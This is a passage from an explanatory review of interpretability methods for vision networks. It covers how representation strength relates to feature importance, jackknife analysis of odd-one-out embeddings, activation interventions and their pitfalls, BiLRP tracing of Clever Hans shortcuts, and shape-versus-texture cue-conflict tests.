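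How strongly a network represents a feature also depends on factors that have little to do with the feature's importance. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In networks that produced a sequence of answers, features reported earlier tended to have stronger representations.

The bias also varies between kinds of vision network. The researchers trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, though the bias was weaker in the penultimate layer. Residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry activations past some layers, favoured shape, although they too learned colour most easily. When each image contained three objects and the questions were about how the objects were related, both kinds of network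 favoured colour and texture over shape, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the penultimate layer.

VGG-16 is a convolutional network without such shortcuts, so its visual bias may partly reflect a tendency to represent simple properties strongly. But these experiments don't provide a general way to correct for the bias, because even its direction depends on the network's design and the task.

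### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting them, to illustrate how little a system's representations can reveal about its computation. For example, suppose you want someone to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. You add a secret 58 to the first and a secret 21 to the second, and hand over 61 and 25. The other person returns their sum, 86, and you subtract 58 and 21 to get 7.

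Fully homomorphic encryption makes it possible to perform any calculation made up of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers. Each step produces a new encrypted number that decrypts to the correct intermediate result. Someone who recorded all the encrypted numbers would see every step of the calculation but find no straightforward trace of the quantities they encode. So a system can compute systematically with a feature even if no simple analysis of its activity can detect that feature.

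This is an argument about what is possible, not a plausible account of VGG-16. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may lead brains and trained networks to use simpler representations.

### What an embedding can miss

The methods for deriving dimensions tend to capture properties that have a large effect on the similarities. In the two-feature network with weights of 10 and 1, an embedding that captured "animal" but not "round" would still reproduce 99.99% of the variance in the dot products, since 100² is 99.99% of 100² + 1². But one of the outputs depends only on "round", which the embedding would omit. VGG-16's embedding also leaves some of the variance unexplained, so it could easily miss a property that the network needs to tell two breeds of dog apart.

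Simulated odd-one-out choices make weak properties somewhat more likely to show up, because the choices don't record how large the similarities are. In the same two-feature network, "animal" decides the choice in the 75% of triplets that contain both animals and other things. In another 19%, the images are all animals or all non-animals, so "round" decides. In the remaining 6%, the images match on both features. But VGG-16 represents many properties strongly, and three random photographs will seldom match on all of them, so a weak property will seldom decide the choice.

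A dimension's importance for the output depends on both its variance and how strongly the output responds to it. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a study of language models, expresses this as

importance = variance × sensitivity

If we measure sensitivity by the square of the second layer's weight, multiplying variance by sensitivity gives "animal" an importance of 100 × 0.1² = 1 and "round" an importance of 1 × 1² = 1. An embedding measures something like the variance, but not the sensitivity.

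In trained networks, the share of variance a direction explains can differ greatly from its effect on performance. *Variance Is Not Importance* describes a test that kept only the eight directions accounting for about 95% of the variance in a language model's activations. The model became about as uncertain about the next word as if it were guessing among 3,441 equally likely options. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studied a network that controlled where an agent stopped to collect a reward. The sixth principal component explained 4.1% of the variance in the network's activations, but clamping it reduced performance by 93% when the agent had no cue.

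Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they are usually trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, which favours directions with high variance regardless of their effect on behaviour.

This makes the visual bias weaker evidence about the networks' strategy. In one version of their abstract, Mahner and colleagues say the bias demonstrates that primarily visual strategies drive the networks' behaviour. But VGG-16 could show the same bias while basing its answers mainly on meaning, if it represented semantic properties weakly and its final layer gave them large weights.

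### Strong features often matter

Strongly represented features can still be important. In the experiments with binary digits, the easy feature determined one of the two answers. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the two-feature networks resembled the easy-only ones because they shared part of the computation. RSA detected what the networks had in common but barely detected how they differed.

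A strong representation can also give a feature more influence on classifiers trained later. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. The two features predicted the new label equally well, and when both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

A network trained on photographs provides similar evidence. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of ResNet50, a residual network trained on ImageNet. They rated a feature as complex if it became easy to read out only in the later layers. Simple features included colours and patches of grass or sky, and complex ones included ears and other parts of objects. Complex features tended to have less influence on the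 network's decisions.

If networks represent simple features more strongly and also rely on them more, variance should be a useful guide to importance on average. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A network that must output a hard feature separately can't replace it with an easy one, whereas a photograph usually contains many clues to the same class, so the network can rely on the easy ones. But Fel and colleagues measured complexity, not variance, and found only a tendency. Their results make it reasonable to examine the strongest dimensions first, but they don't show that a particular weak dimension is unimportant.

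### Does training avoid odd solutions?

Another reply is that most of the solutions Braun and colleagues describe may never arise in practice. They make no assumption about how a network reaches its solution, and note that training may favour some solutions over others.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) supports this idea with a theorem about linear networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. In the theory, these steps act like an added penalty on weights for which individual examples call for large adjustments. In the two-feature network, if the training labels contain random error, this penalty is proportional to a² + 1/a² + 2, so it favours treating both features alike.

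Ziyin and Chuang study a model in which a linear network sits between fixed layers. Almost all solutions with the lowest possible error have mismatched representations across networks. But the solutions that also minimise the penalty have representations that match at every layer, apart from rotation and overall scale, even if the networks differ in width, depth and the form of their input. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), which introduced the theorem, shows such a match between networks trained on differently transformed images of digits.

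However, Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that can break the match, including weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Weight decay makes each network's similarities depend on the form of its input, so two networks with differently transformed inputs no longer match. In real networks, a similarity score has been only around 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

Training also doesn't always produce the same similarity matrix. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives the example of four units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most to one direction, and these preferred directions are 90° apart. If they are north, east, south and west, then north and east activate different units and have a similarity of 0. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45°, the units still encode direction perfectly,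 but north and east now share a unit and have a similarity of 0.5.

The researchers then trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct a handwritten character rotated to 180 angles. The networks settled on different preferred angles, which affected how similarly they represented two rotated images (a correlation of 0.76) but not how well they reconstructed them (0.03). So training can produce networks that perform equally well but have different similarity matrices, even if no one alters their weights afterwards.

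It is unclear how much this matters for photographs of objects, which are usually upright. The effect also shrinks when many units with broad, overlapping responses cover the same range. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that rotation changed the similarities in three networks trained on photographs, but they didn't show that the different versions were equally useful for recognition.

### What full similarity guarantees

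Very similar representations do limit how much two networks can differ in what they can do. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make this precise in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Information is "usable" if it improves the predictions that a given family of functions, such as all linear functions, can make. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither contains usable information about the answer that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if functions in the family can reconstruct each one perfectly from the other.

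Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the image. The proof requires that each image always produces the same activations, and that applying one reader after another gives a reader in the same family. Functional similarity doesn't imply representational similarity, because two networks can be equally good at recognising dogs even if only one of them also represents the background.

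The researchers compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision models. To measure functional similarity, they connected one network's activations to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and checked how much accuracy the combined network kept. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the combined network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. But many pairs with low representational similarity also passed this test. All the comparisons were between networks of the same general type, and none included transformers.

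The measured similarity depends heavily on the choice of readers. For the two-feature networks in which the first layer multiplies "animal" by 1 or by 10, the representations are perfectly similar if the readers can be any linear function, because a linear function can multiply or divide "animal" by 10. The similarity falls to 0.60 if the readers can only rotate the activations and rescale them all by the same amount. Almudévar and Ortega found that RSA scores correlated strongly with this more restrictive measure, which helps explain how RSA can show a difference between networks that have the same information.

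The guarantee also weakens quickly when similarity is less than perfect. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several common similarity scores measure how well the best linear readouts from two systems agree on average over many possible tasks. Two systems can therefore score high and still disagree widely on the task of interest. The correlation between VGG-16's similarities and people's was only 0.55, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that the network and people could perform the same tasks.

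Even perfect similarity between two systems' representations would show only that the same information was available to both, not that both used it. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change the information inside it and check whether its answer changes.

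## Testing what the network's decisions depend on

VGG-16 and people could have different dimensions and still make the same choices for the same reasons. To find out which dimensions matter for individual choices, Mahner and colleagues (2025) used the jackknife. They removed one dimension at a time from an embedding and measured how much the predicted choice changed. They took the size of the change as the dimension's relevance to that choice.

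### The jackknife

In the SPoSE example with the dog, the beetle and the spoon, the embedding gave the dog and the beetle a 0.64 probability of going together. Deleting the "animal" column lowers their similarity from 2.1 to 0.1, and the softmax then gives

P(dog and beetle) = e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + e^0.1 + e^1.25) = 1.11 / 5.70 ≈ 0.19

Repeating this for each column gives the following results:

| Column removed | Dog and beetle | Dog and spoon | Beetle and spoon | P(dog and beetle) |
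|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| animal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| metal | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| round | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

"Animal" is by far the most relevant dimension here. Removing "metal" or "round" raises the probability, because both make the beetle more similar to the spoon.

For each triplet in a random sample of 10 million, Mahner and colleagues found the most relevant dimension in the human embedding and in VGG-16's. They then looked up whether raters had called that dimension visual, semantic or mixed. Semantic dimensions were most relevant to people's choices, while visual and mixed ones were more relevant to VGG-16's.

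In a "sizable fraction" of cases, people and the network made the same choice even though their representations differed strongly. For example, given a strawberry, a tomato and a hammer, both might pick the hammer as the odd one out, people because the other two are food and the network because the other two are red.

The researchers also concluded that people and the network differ more in their choices than in their dimensions. Part of this result may come from counting only the top dimension in each triplet. If a semantic dimension had a relevance of 0.30 in every triplet and a visual one had 0.25, only the semantic one would ever be counted, and the visual one would seem not to matter.

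The jackknife can also underestimate the importance of overlapping dimensions. Suppose two animals each score 2 on both "animal" and "furry", and a third object scores 0 on both. The animals have a similarity of 8 and are paired with a probability of 0.999. Removing either dimension only lowers this to 0.96, but removing both lowers it to 0.33. Each dimension seems almost irrelevant because the other is enough to determine the choice. Removing dimensions in groups avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues did this in 2026 by setting half of each network's dimensions to zero.

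The jackknife's main limitation for conclusions about strategy is that it only deletes a column from the embedding of VGG-16's simulated choices, leaving the network's activations and class labels unchanged. It therefore shows which dimensions the embedding needs to predict a choice, but not which information VGG-16 needs to recognise a tomato.

The method is more useful for finding where a model fails to predict people's choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applied it to the human embedding to find the most relevant dimension for each triplet. It then calculated, for each dimension, how often language models' representations failed to predict the human choice on the triplets where that dimension was most relevant. A high failure rate for "metallic", for example, would suggest that the models' representations don't capture how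 people use that property, whatever the models' own strategy is.

### Turning the top dimension into a reason

If the jackknife identified people's real reasons, researchers could teach those reasons to a model. E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* with multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. They used the jackknife on the 66-dimension SPoSE embedding to find the top dimension for each of 80,000 human choices. For each choice, a language model then wrote a short analysis of the three objects in terms of that dimension. The researchers added the human choice to the end of each analysis and trained the multimodal models on these texts and about 229,000 examples of other tasks.

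They tested three sizes of the Qwen3-VL model on 453,642 triplets that they had kept out of the training. The table shows how often the models chose the same odd one out as people:

| Parameters | Original model, immediate answer | Original model, reasoning step by step | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

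The gains over immediate answers are 15 to 19 percentage points, but immediate answers are little better than guessing. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, which is a fairer baseline, the gains are 3.4, 4.7 and 0.8 points. All three trained models score well below the estimated maximum of 68.7%, and also below the 64.1% that the SPoSE embedding achieves.

Several control experiments suggest that the written reasons contributed to the improvement. Training a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, on the choices alone barely changed its accuracy, from 56.6% to 56.2%, while training it on choices with reasons raised it to 59.3%. For the smallest Qwen3-VL model, replacing the reasons with generic ones gave an accuracy of only 47.6%, and replacing them with the name of the dimension gave 42.8%. Naming the dimension in the prompt of the untrained model lowered its accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%. This last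 result is weak evidence about whether the dimension was right, because the model often got stuck in a loop, listing irrelevant properties until it ran out of space for an answer.

A generated reason can improve a model's predictions even if it isn't the reason people had for their choice. E and colleagues had another model rate a sample of the reasons. It rated 93% as using the assigned dimension, but only 73% as factually correct, 70% as logically valid and 55% as free of forced associations. In one example, people picked the corset as the odd one out from a corset, a piggy bank and some bacon. The assigned dimension was "food-related", so the language model wrote that the savings in a piggy bank could pay for food, including bacon. When a different language model wrote the reasons, more were factually correct (81%), but the trained model's accuracy stayed about the same, at 56.5%.

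Some of the strange reasons may come from how E and colleagues rank the dimensions. They use the absolute change in probability when a dimension is removed, so a dimension that counts against the choice can rank first. Suppose a participant sees a dog, a beetle and a spoon and picks the dog as the odd one out, a choice to which the embedding gives a probability of 0.27. Removing "metal", which the beetle and spoon share, lowers the probability to 0.12. Removing "animal", which the dog and beetle share, raises it to 0.61. Because the second change is larger, the method would select "animal" to explain why the participant grouped the beetle with the spoon.

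To test whether the top dimension matters, one could train the same model on equally long and well-written reasons about a randomly chosen dimension. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come from practice at comparing objects in detail. If it didn't, the top dimension would contain useful information about people's choices, but it could still be only one of several properties a participant considered. E and colleagues acknowledge that using a single dimension ignores combinations of properties.

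It is also unclear whether the trained models base their answers on the reasons they write. One could test this by changing "food-related" to "metallic" halfway through a written reason and checking whether the final answer changes.

### Changing the activations

Testing what a network's own decisions depend on requires changing the network's activations. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Find the direction, or pattern across a layer's units, that corresponds to the dimension.
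2. Remove this pattern from an image's activations, or change how strongly it is present.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered activations and record how the network's output changes.
4. Repeat the test with random directions, making changes of the same size.

The fourth step is necessary because any large change can disrupt a network. If removing the "animal" dimension lowers the score for "dog" no more than removing a random direction does, the drop is not specific to the "animal" dimension.

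If h is the activation vector and w is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the altered activations are

h′ = h − (h · w)w

For example, the dog's activations from earlier were (3, 1, 0). If the direction for "animal" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product is 2.6, so removing the direction gives (3, 1, 0) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.44, −1.08, 0).

For VGG-16's penultimate layer, the third step is easy, since only a weighted sum separates this layer from the class scores. If v contains a class's weights, removing the direction changes the score for that class by

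−(h · w)(v · w)

If the weights for "dog" are (1, 1, 0), the score falls by 2.6 × 1.4 = 3.64, from 4 to 0.36. If they are (4, −3, 1), v · w is 0, so the score doesn't change, however strongly the layer represents "animal".

The regression that Mahner and colleagues used to score new images gives a candidate direction for each of VGG-16's 70 dimensions. They could have removed the directions for the visual dimensions, then those for the semantic ones, and compared the loss of accuracy. This comparison would directly test whether the network's answers depend mainly on visual properties, but their 2025 study didn't include it.

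The best direction for reading a property isn't always the direction in which the property changes the activations. Suppose unit 1 responds to animals and to brightness, and unit 2 responds only to brightness. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 isolates the response to animals, so the reading direction is (1, −1). But adding an animal to the image changes only unit 1, so the activations move along (1, 0). If the animal adds 2 to unit 1, removing the reading direction takes 1 away from unit 1 and adds 1 to unit 2. Later layers would then respond as if the image were brighter. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) addresses this problem by learning both directions for each concept.

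### Interventions in vision networks

Several recent studies have intervened on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector called a token. The layers update the tokens by passing information between them.

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) studied a vision transformer trained to classify photographs. In each layer, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) estimated the distance to the surface in each image patch. Removing the direction the probe uses raised the probe's error by 49–165%. Removing random directions mostly had very little effect, although it raised the error by about 9% in the first layer.

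These numbers don't show that the network uses depth. Removing the probe's direction makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every patch, so it gives the same estimate everywhere, and its error would change even if the network never used that direction. Comparing against the removal of random directions doesn't solve this problem, because the probe doesn't use them. Sanghavi acknowledges that the test concerns the probe, and that a causal claim about classification would require measuring the class scores.

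In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) ran a better test on PixArt-α, a transformer that generates images from text. The input images showed a red and a blue sphere from different angles. The spheres' centres always appeared at the same pixels, so their positions didn't reveal the camera's direction. At the sixth block of layers, the viewing direction corresponded to a plane spanned by two directions in the activations. Ding removed this plane from the tokens for the spheres and measured how accurately linear probes could read the viewing direction in later blocks. Guessing would give an error of 90°.

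| Removed at block 6 | Share of variance | Error at the next block | Error at the last block | Change in the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| plane for viewing direction | 31% | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| six other directions | 34% | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
| random plane | 0.2% | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.68 |

The six other directions are the most informative control, because together they contain slightly more variance than the plane. Removing them changed the model's output almost four times as much as removing the plane did, but hardly affected the probes. A random plane is a much weaker control because it contains so little of the variance. In Sanghavi's network, which has 768 numbers per token, a random direction would contain only about 0.13% of the variance on average. So if removing a dimension does more harm than removing a random direction, that may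 only be because it removes much more of the variance.

Later blocks therefore got much of their information about the viewing direction from this plane. But when Ding changed the plane to rotate the generated view by 90° or 180°, the view moved by at most 7°. The edits instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground. Ding explains that the viewpoint depends on evidence spread over the floor, the shadows and the background, while the edits affected only the tokens for the spheres. So a direction can carry information to later layers without controlling the output property it is named after.

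Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether changing a network's activations changed its answer. They trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes, then used activation patching, which copies activations from one image into the network while it processes another. For example, they copied the activations of a square's tokens from an image with two objects into the network while it processed an image containing only that square, and checked whether it now answered "two".

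In the middle layers, copying the square's token from one image to the other changed the answer, even though the square was the same in both images and probes could recover little information about the count from its token. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the objects' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying these tokens had no effect. By then, the answer depended on a separate token that collects information from the whole image. Probes could already read the count from that token in the middle layers, where copying it did not yet change the answer. These patterns were consistent across 20 pairs of images.

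This is direct evidence that information can be easy to read without affecting a decision at that point in the network, and that activations with a large effect can be hard to read. Patching also had limits, since in one image with three objects, copying the rectangle's token raised the answer from one to two but never to three. The middle-layer tokens evidently affected the count without accurately encoding it.

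Removing and adding a concept can also have different effects. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, the network ResNet18 classified a photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. In two separate tests, removing a concept didn't change the predicted class, so the driveway label evidently didn't require either of the removed concepts. Adding another concept afterwards changed the prediction to an apartment building with 22% confidence in one test and to a runway with 57% confidence in the other. Both tests used the same image, so they don't show how general this is.

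Removing a concept can weaken a prediction without changing the predicted class, for example by cutting that class's lead over the runner-up from ten points to one. To detect such effects, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) measures the difference between the scores for two classes, such as beagle and English foxhound. It removes the concepts ranked as most important for this difference and compares the effect with that of removing concepts ranked at random or by their importance for a single class.

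### How interventions can mislead

Later layers may compensate for an intervention. In Ding's experiment, the error rose to 36.6° and then fell to 13.1°, so the later blocks recovered much of the viewing direction from information the edit had left intact. Someone who looked only at the last block would underestimate how much the network normally relied on the plane.

Sanghavi found a similar pattern after replacing the depth component of one image's activations with that of another. A replacement at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect on the probe one layer later, but only 18% four layers later. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. Alternatively, depth may correspond to a different direction in each layer, so that the later probes no longer measure the part that changed.

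Information can also spread beyond the place where a researcher removes it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared images with versions that lacked a particular cue. In one set of images, birds appeared on backgrounds of land or water, and the background was the cue. At each layer, the researchers replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without it, then ran the rest of the network. They measured the result as

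(score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue)

If a class scores 10 with the cue, 6 without it and 7 after the replacement, the replacement undid (10 − 7) / (10 − 6) = 0.75, or three-quarters, of the cue's effect. This fraction was high in the early layers. As the network processed the image, the cue's effect on the activations spread to other locations, and the replacement stopped working in later layers, although the cue still influenced the answer. A failed intervention in a late layer therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the cue.

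Correlated features cause the opposite problem, because an intervention may succeed for the wrong reason. If most animals in the training images are furry, the direction that predicts "animal" may contain a lot of information about fur. Removing that direction could then lower the score for "dog" even if the network relied only on fur. Measuring the effect on other features helps. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the effect on the intended feature by the average effect on all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the edit affected the intended feature no more than it affected the others on average. This works in experiments where the features are known, but for photographs, nobody has a complete list of the features an edit might affect.

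Removing many strong features at once makes it even harder to tell which of them mattered. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) tested a network that matches images with text. The network's accuracy fell sharply when researchers set the most active features of a sparse autoencoder to zero or reversed their sign. This shows that the features together contain information needed for classification. But the most active features also make up much of the representation, so removing them would probably lower accuracy however they were labeled.

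Altered activations can also be unlike any that the network produces. In the example above, removing "animal" gave the dog's second unit an activation of −1.08. VGG-16 sets negative activations in this layer to zero, so its final layer never receives a negative value from a real image. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations. These can be harmless, but they can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. The output may then change as a researcher predicted, even though the network doesn't work that way on ordinary images.

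Unnatural activations can hide an effect too. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an intervention meant to strengthen a feature accidentally pushed it in the opposite direction. The next step set the resulting negative value to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the feature did nothing. Copying activations from real images, as Huang and Chang did, keeps each copied part realistic, although the combination may still be one that no image would produce.

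The effects of separate interventions don't necessarily add up. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers removed features from a language model one after another, starting with the most important. The share of answers that changed rose to 31% after they removed 96 features, then fell to 10% after they removed all 126. The last features had apparently pushed the answers in different directions. Testing only the complete set would have missed most of the effect.

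A convincing test of a dimension would remove different amounts of it at several layers, measure the effect on the scores of related and unrelated classes, and compare that with the effect of equally large changes in other directions. It would also check whether strengthening the dimension has the opposite effect.

### Tracing similarities back to the image

A researcher has to choose a feature before intervening on it. The BiLRP method helps find candidate features by tracing the similarity of two images back to pairs of regions, one in each image. It works for similarities computed as dot products, which Mahner and colleagues used for VGG-16.

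A dot product is a sum with one term per unit, so the first step is to work out how much each region contributed to each unit's activation. An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's activation among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. BiLRP applies LRP to both images, multiplies the contributions for every pair of regions, and sums the products over all units.

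Suppose two photographs each show a truck and a logo, and the network has only two units. The table shows how much each region contributes to their activations:

| | Truck in photo A | Logo in photo A | Truck in photo B | Logo in photo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unit 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The activations are (2, 3) for photo A and (1, 3) for photo B, so the similarity is 2×1 + 3×3 = 11. The two trucks contribute 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, and the two logos contribute 0×0 + 2×3 = 6. The remaining 3 comes from pairing the truck in photo A with the logo in photo B. So most of the similarity comes from the logos, even though both photos show trucks.

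Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used BiLRP to study networks trained without class labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). A Clever Hans effect occurs when a machine learning system gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The term comes from a horse named Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him.

One of the networks, PubMedCLIP, had learned from medical images and their captions. It represented X-rays of patients with COVID-19 as similar, but BiLRP traced the similarity between examples to text printed on the images. A classifier built on this network was 88.6% accurate overall, but the data came from two collections, one of which contained no COVID-19 cases. On the other, more varied collection, the classifier was 75.2% accurate and wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without it.

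The researchers found similar problems with ordinary photographs. CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained on images alone, relied on the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three networks responded to the people in the photographs and not to the fish. The researchers suggest that this comes from how the networks learn. For example, SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is a reliable clue that two crops belong together.

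BiLRP explains a similarity, not a classification, so a classifier built on the same network might still ignore the logo. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore tested classifiers on images where the suspicious feature no longer helped to identify the class:

| Network | Test | Original accuracy | Accuracy when the feature no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | trucks, with a logo on every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
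| SimCLR | fish, only photographs with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | fish, only photographs with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| network trained with labels | trucks, with a logo on every image | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| network trained with labels | fish, only photographs with people | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The classifiers had inherited some of the irrelevant clues, but they lost much less accuracy than the BiLRP examples might suggest. Even Barlow Twins still correctly identified about three-quarters of the fish, so its representation must have contained other useful information. The networks trained with labels lost less accuracy, which suggests that VGG-16 may be less prone to these errors.

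In an early layer of CLIP, the researchers then removed the groups of units that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the original trucks stayed about the same, at 85.2%, and accuracy on the trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. This improvement is much better evidence than the similarities alone that the units for text had caused the errors.

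## Images designed to separate strategies

Researchers can change a network's activations to find out what its decisions depend on, but they can't do the same to a person. To compare networks with people, they change the images instead. As in the earlier example of the elephant, the guitar and the chair, different strategies often lead to the same answer for ordinary images, so researchers need images for which the strategies lead to different answers.

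*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. An observer who relies on the bird and one who relies on the background give different answers only when the background is mismatched, such as a lake behind a landbird. If one photograph in 20 has a mismatched background, a test with 1,000 random photographs contains only about 50 that distinguish the two strategies.

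Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make a network's strategy more like a person's either. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could do very well by detecting traces of the camera that people can't see.

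### A test for the "animal" dimension

A named dimension can help find images for such a test. VGG-16's animal-related dimension gives low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. If the network's labels depend on this dimension, it should tend to get these images wrong. VGG-16 has no output for "animal", but many of its 1,000 classes are kinds of animal, so an experimenter can count any of those as the answer "animal". The two hypotheses then make these predictions:

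| Photographs | Score on the dimension | Answer if labels depend on the dimension | Answer if labels depend on other information about animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical animals | high | animal | animal |
| low-scoring animals | low | often not an animal | animal |
| cages and mesh | high | often an animal | not an animal |
| ordinary objects | low | not an animal | not an animal |

Only the low-scoring animals and the cages can separate the hypotheses. An experiment could have four steps:

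1. Select low-scoring photographs of animals and high-scoring photographs of cages or mesh, leaving out cages that contain an animal.
2. Match each one with a control. For an animal, this is a high-scoring photograph of the same species with a similar size and background. For a cage, it is a low-scoring object of similar size and brightness.
3. Show people each photograph for a fraction of a second and ask whether it contains an animal.
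4. Compare how often people and VGG-16 make mistakes on the selected photographs and on the controls.

If VGG-16 labeled 30% of the cages and 2% of their controls as animals, while people rarely made either mistake, this would be good evidence that the network and people use different information. If VGG-16, like people, gets the cages right, the dimension probably matters little for this decision, however well its name fits. If people miss the low-scoring animals too, the photographs may just be hard to make out.

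Matching can't rule out every other explanation. For example, the low-scoring photographs might show animals from unusual angles, which could cause errors unrelated to the dimension. So the experimenter should also remove the dimension's direction from the activations. If the dimension causes the errors, VGG-16 should then stop mistaking cages for animals.

### Shape against texture

The best-known images of this kind combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues introduced them in 2018 to compare people with networks trained on ImageNet. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture using the surface patterns of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the set as 1,280 images from 16 classes, made from 160 pictures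 used for shape and 48 used for texture.

An observer who answers "cat" has gone by shape, and one who answers "elephant" has gone by texture. The usual summary is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Adults have a shape bias of about 0.96, while networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4 (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*). For years, "texture bias" was the standard account of how these networks differ from people.

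The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim and colleagues give an example in which two very different networks get the same score:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| network A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.80 |
| network B | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.80 |

Network B can hardly recognise anything in these images. A network's shape bias can also rise merely because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

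Networks often give neither the shape label nor the texture label. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks trained on ImageNet choose among all their classes, the networks gave the shape label for 4% of the images and the texture label for 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers were left out of the shape bias. With a restricted set of labels, as is usual in this test, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias of the same networks on the same images would be 0.16 with all classes and 0.40 with the restricted set.

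The images have problems too. People in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about which object a texture came from. Their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture also fills the background, so it covers a larger area than the shape, and that some textures contain recognisable outlines. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

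### Removing shape or texture separately

Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by weakening one kind of information at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. They cut photographs into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6×6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts as well. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges fairly sharp. Twenty people and 12 networks sorted the images into 16 classes. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs:

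| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
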